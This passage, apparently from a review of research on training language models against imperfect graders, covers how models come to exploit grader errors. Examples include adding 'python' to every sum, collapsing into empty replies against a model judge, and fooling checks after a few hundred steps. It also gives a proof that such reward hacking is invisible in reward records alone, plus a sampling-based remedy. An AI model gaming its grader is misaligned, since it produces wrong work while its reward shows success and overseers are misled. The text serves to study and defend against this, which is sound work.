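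Moya and colleagues show that two things determine whether this share grows. One is whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The other is how common accepted errors already are, because each one adds to the pressure to produce more.

They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the grader's verdicts alone. Suppose two tasks have the same grader, but every accepted answer is correct in the first task and some are wrong in the second. The rewards are the same, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. No program can distinguish the two tasks from that record alone. The proof doesn't apply to a person who reads the answers and knows the subject, because that person has a separate source of information about correctness.

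Their remedy is to check some of the accepted answers and use the results to adjust the training updates. If the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the grader's rewards, it makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. This guarantee applies only to the model in its current state, so the adjustment has to remain strong enough as the model changes. In an experiment, a language model's accuracy was falling while its reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the fall.

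Checks on a small random sample will usually miss a rare grader error until training has made it more common.

### Why some studies find little harm and others a collapse

The effect of a grader error depends partly on how often the model already makes the error that the grader accepts. Egashira and colleagues' training runs each produced 128,000 replies. A phrase that initially appears in 5% of replies would occur thousands of times in such a run, while one that initially appears in one reply in a million would probably never occur. Their instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", so the grader fault that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

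But from the start, the tests accepted some of the errors that Zhang's models made, and those errors didn't spread. A likely reason is that each error worked only on its own task. A wrong program for sorting a list gets no reward on a task about dates, whereas adding "python" was rewarded on every sum. In the largest group of verified errors that Zhang examined, all 55 programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on a single wrong program.

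Chance also affects whether a model finds a grader error it can exploit on every input. Gupta and Joshi report training against a model judge ten times, changing only the random seed. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe.

Longer training gives a model more time to find such an error. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, the rewards from the ordinary and isomorphic checks separated only after about 250 steps, and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge began to fail only after about 450. Stopping at 200 steps would have made both graders look safe. Zhang's 800-step extension makes it less likely that the original runs ended too early, but a larger model might find a shortcut that works across many tasks. Testing that would require repeating Zhang's comparison with a stronger model.
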